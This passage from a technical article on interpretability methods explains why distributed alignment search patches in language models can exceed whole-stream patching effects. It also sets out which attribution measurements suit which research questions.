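The swap acted mostly through later layers. When Guo, Du and Chen held the outputs of late attention and MLP layers at their clean values, 82% of the squared effect disappeared. On the name task, the same first-layer MLP had a negative score, while attention in layers 9 and 10 had the most positive. They conclude that the score describes a component on a particular task with a particular kind of replacement, rather than a permanent role.

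### Learned directions with inflated effects

Even on the whole-model view, a large effect need not be part of a component's role, because an intervention can produce effects that the model's ordinary activations don't. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) studies distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction in the residual stream. The experimenter patches in activations from another prompt, but only along that direction, which is trained so that the patch pushes the model towards the other prompt's answer. Such a patch often has a larger effect than replacing the whole stream at the same place.

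This is possible because the rest of the stream's change can push the output back. Let *g* be the gradient of the output and let δ now be the full difference between the two streams. To first order, the effects are

$$\text{whole stream: } g\cdot\delta, \qquad \text{direction } d\text{: } (g\cdot d)(d\cdot\delta)$$

where *d* has length 1. Suppose δ = (1, 0) and *g* = (1, 1). Replacing the whole stream has an effect of 1. Patching along the direction halfway between δ and *g* has an effect of about 1.21, while the remaining perpendicular part has an effect of −0.21. The learned patch moves the stream partly along the second coordinate, which doesn't differ between the two prompts at all.

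For a single pair of prompts, the largest possible effect of one direction is

$$\tfrac12\,\|g\|\,\|\delta\|\,(1+\cos\theta)$$

compared with ‖*g*‖‖δ‖ cos θ for the whole stream. Training can therefore exploit gain in a direction that the natural change barely uses. For tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz found a median angle of 79.7 degrees between the average change in the final stream and the direction that determines the answer. At that angle, one direction can have about 3.3 times the effect of the whole stream.

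DAS is usually trained to raise the probability of the other prompt's answer. Across 14 models, DAS trained this way produced median effects of 1.64 to 3.00 times the whole-stream effect at this point. When trained instead to match the whole-stream effect, it differed from that effect by a median of only 3%, so the excess came mainly from the training objective.

In six smaller models, DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-stream patching at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B judged a movie review, and the researchers patched the stream at the verb "cherished" in layer 10. Whole-stream patching there had 0.09 times the effect of switching the whole review, and DAS had 0.86 times that effect. With later attention weights frozen, the DAS figure fell to 0.09. The learned patch had made later heads attend more to the verb, which increased the patch's own gain.

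At 4,300 locations, DAS changed the output although whole-stream patching had no significant positive effect, even when combined with another part of the same layer. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 0.04 on the same scale. Freezing attention removed 75% of their total.

Researchers disagree about whether such effects are illusions or evidence of a mechanism that the model has but doesn't normally use. Tanyel and Ayvaz leave that question open but recommend reporting whole-stream patching alongside any learned effect. An effect that appears only with the learned direction shows that the model can respond to the edit, but not that it normally uses that location for the task. This comparison separates natural effects from those that training has enlarged, but it doesn't isolate what the component wrote, because whole-stream patching still includes downstream gain.

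### Matching the score to the question

Gain belongs in some of these measurements and not in others, depending on what the researcher wants to know.

| Question | Suitable measurement | Downstream gain |
|---|---|---|
| What will this edit do? | The effect of the same edit in the same context, or a gradient estimate if the edit is small | Keep it |
| Which components does the answer depend on most? | Ablation or patching effects, with joint ablations to find backups | Keep it |
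| Which components write most towards the answer? | Direct effects, or effects divided by gain | Leave out or divide out |
| What computation does a component perform? | Its activations, its connections and interventions across contexts | Study it separately |

An engineer who edits a model to suppress a behaviour needs to predict how the whole model will respond, including any downstream amplification. Dividing the measured effect by the downstream gain would remove that information.

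In the earlier toy example, ablating component A has the larger effect, but component B writes more towards the answer, so which one ranks first depends on which of these a researcher is looking for.

Effect size alone can't distinguish a head that copies a name from one that directs another head's attention to it. Path patching can trace the effect's route, and the interaction effect can show whether the component's influence depends on the prompt. Even then, saying that a head "performs addition" requires evidence that it carries addition specifically, and Quirke's transfer test did not provide that evidence.
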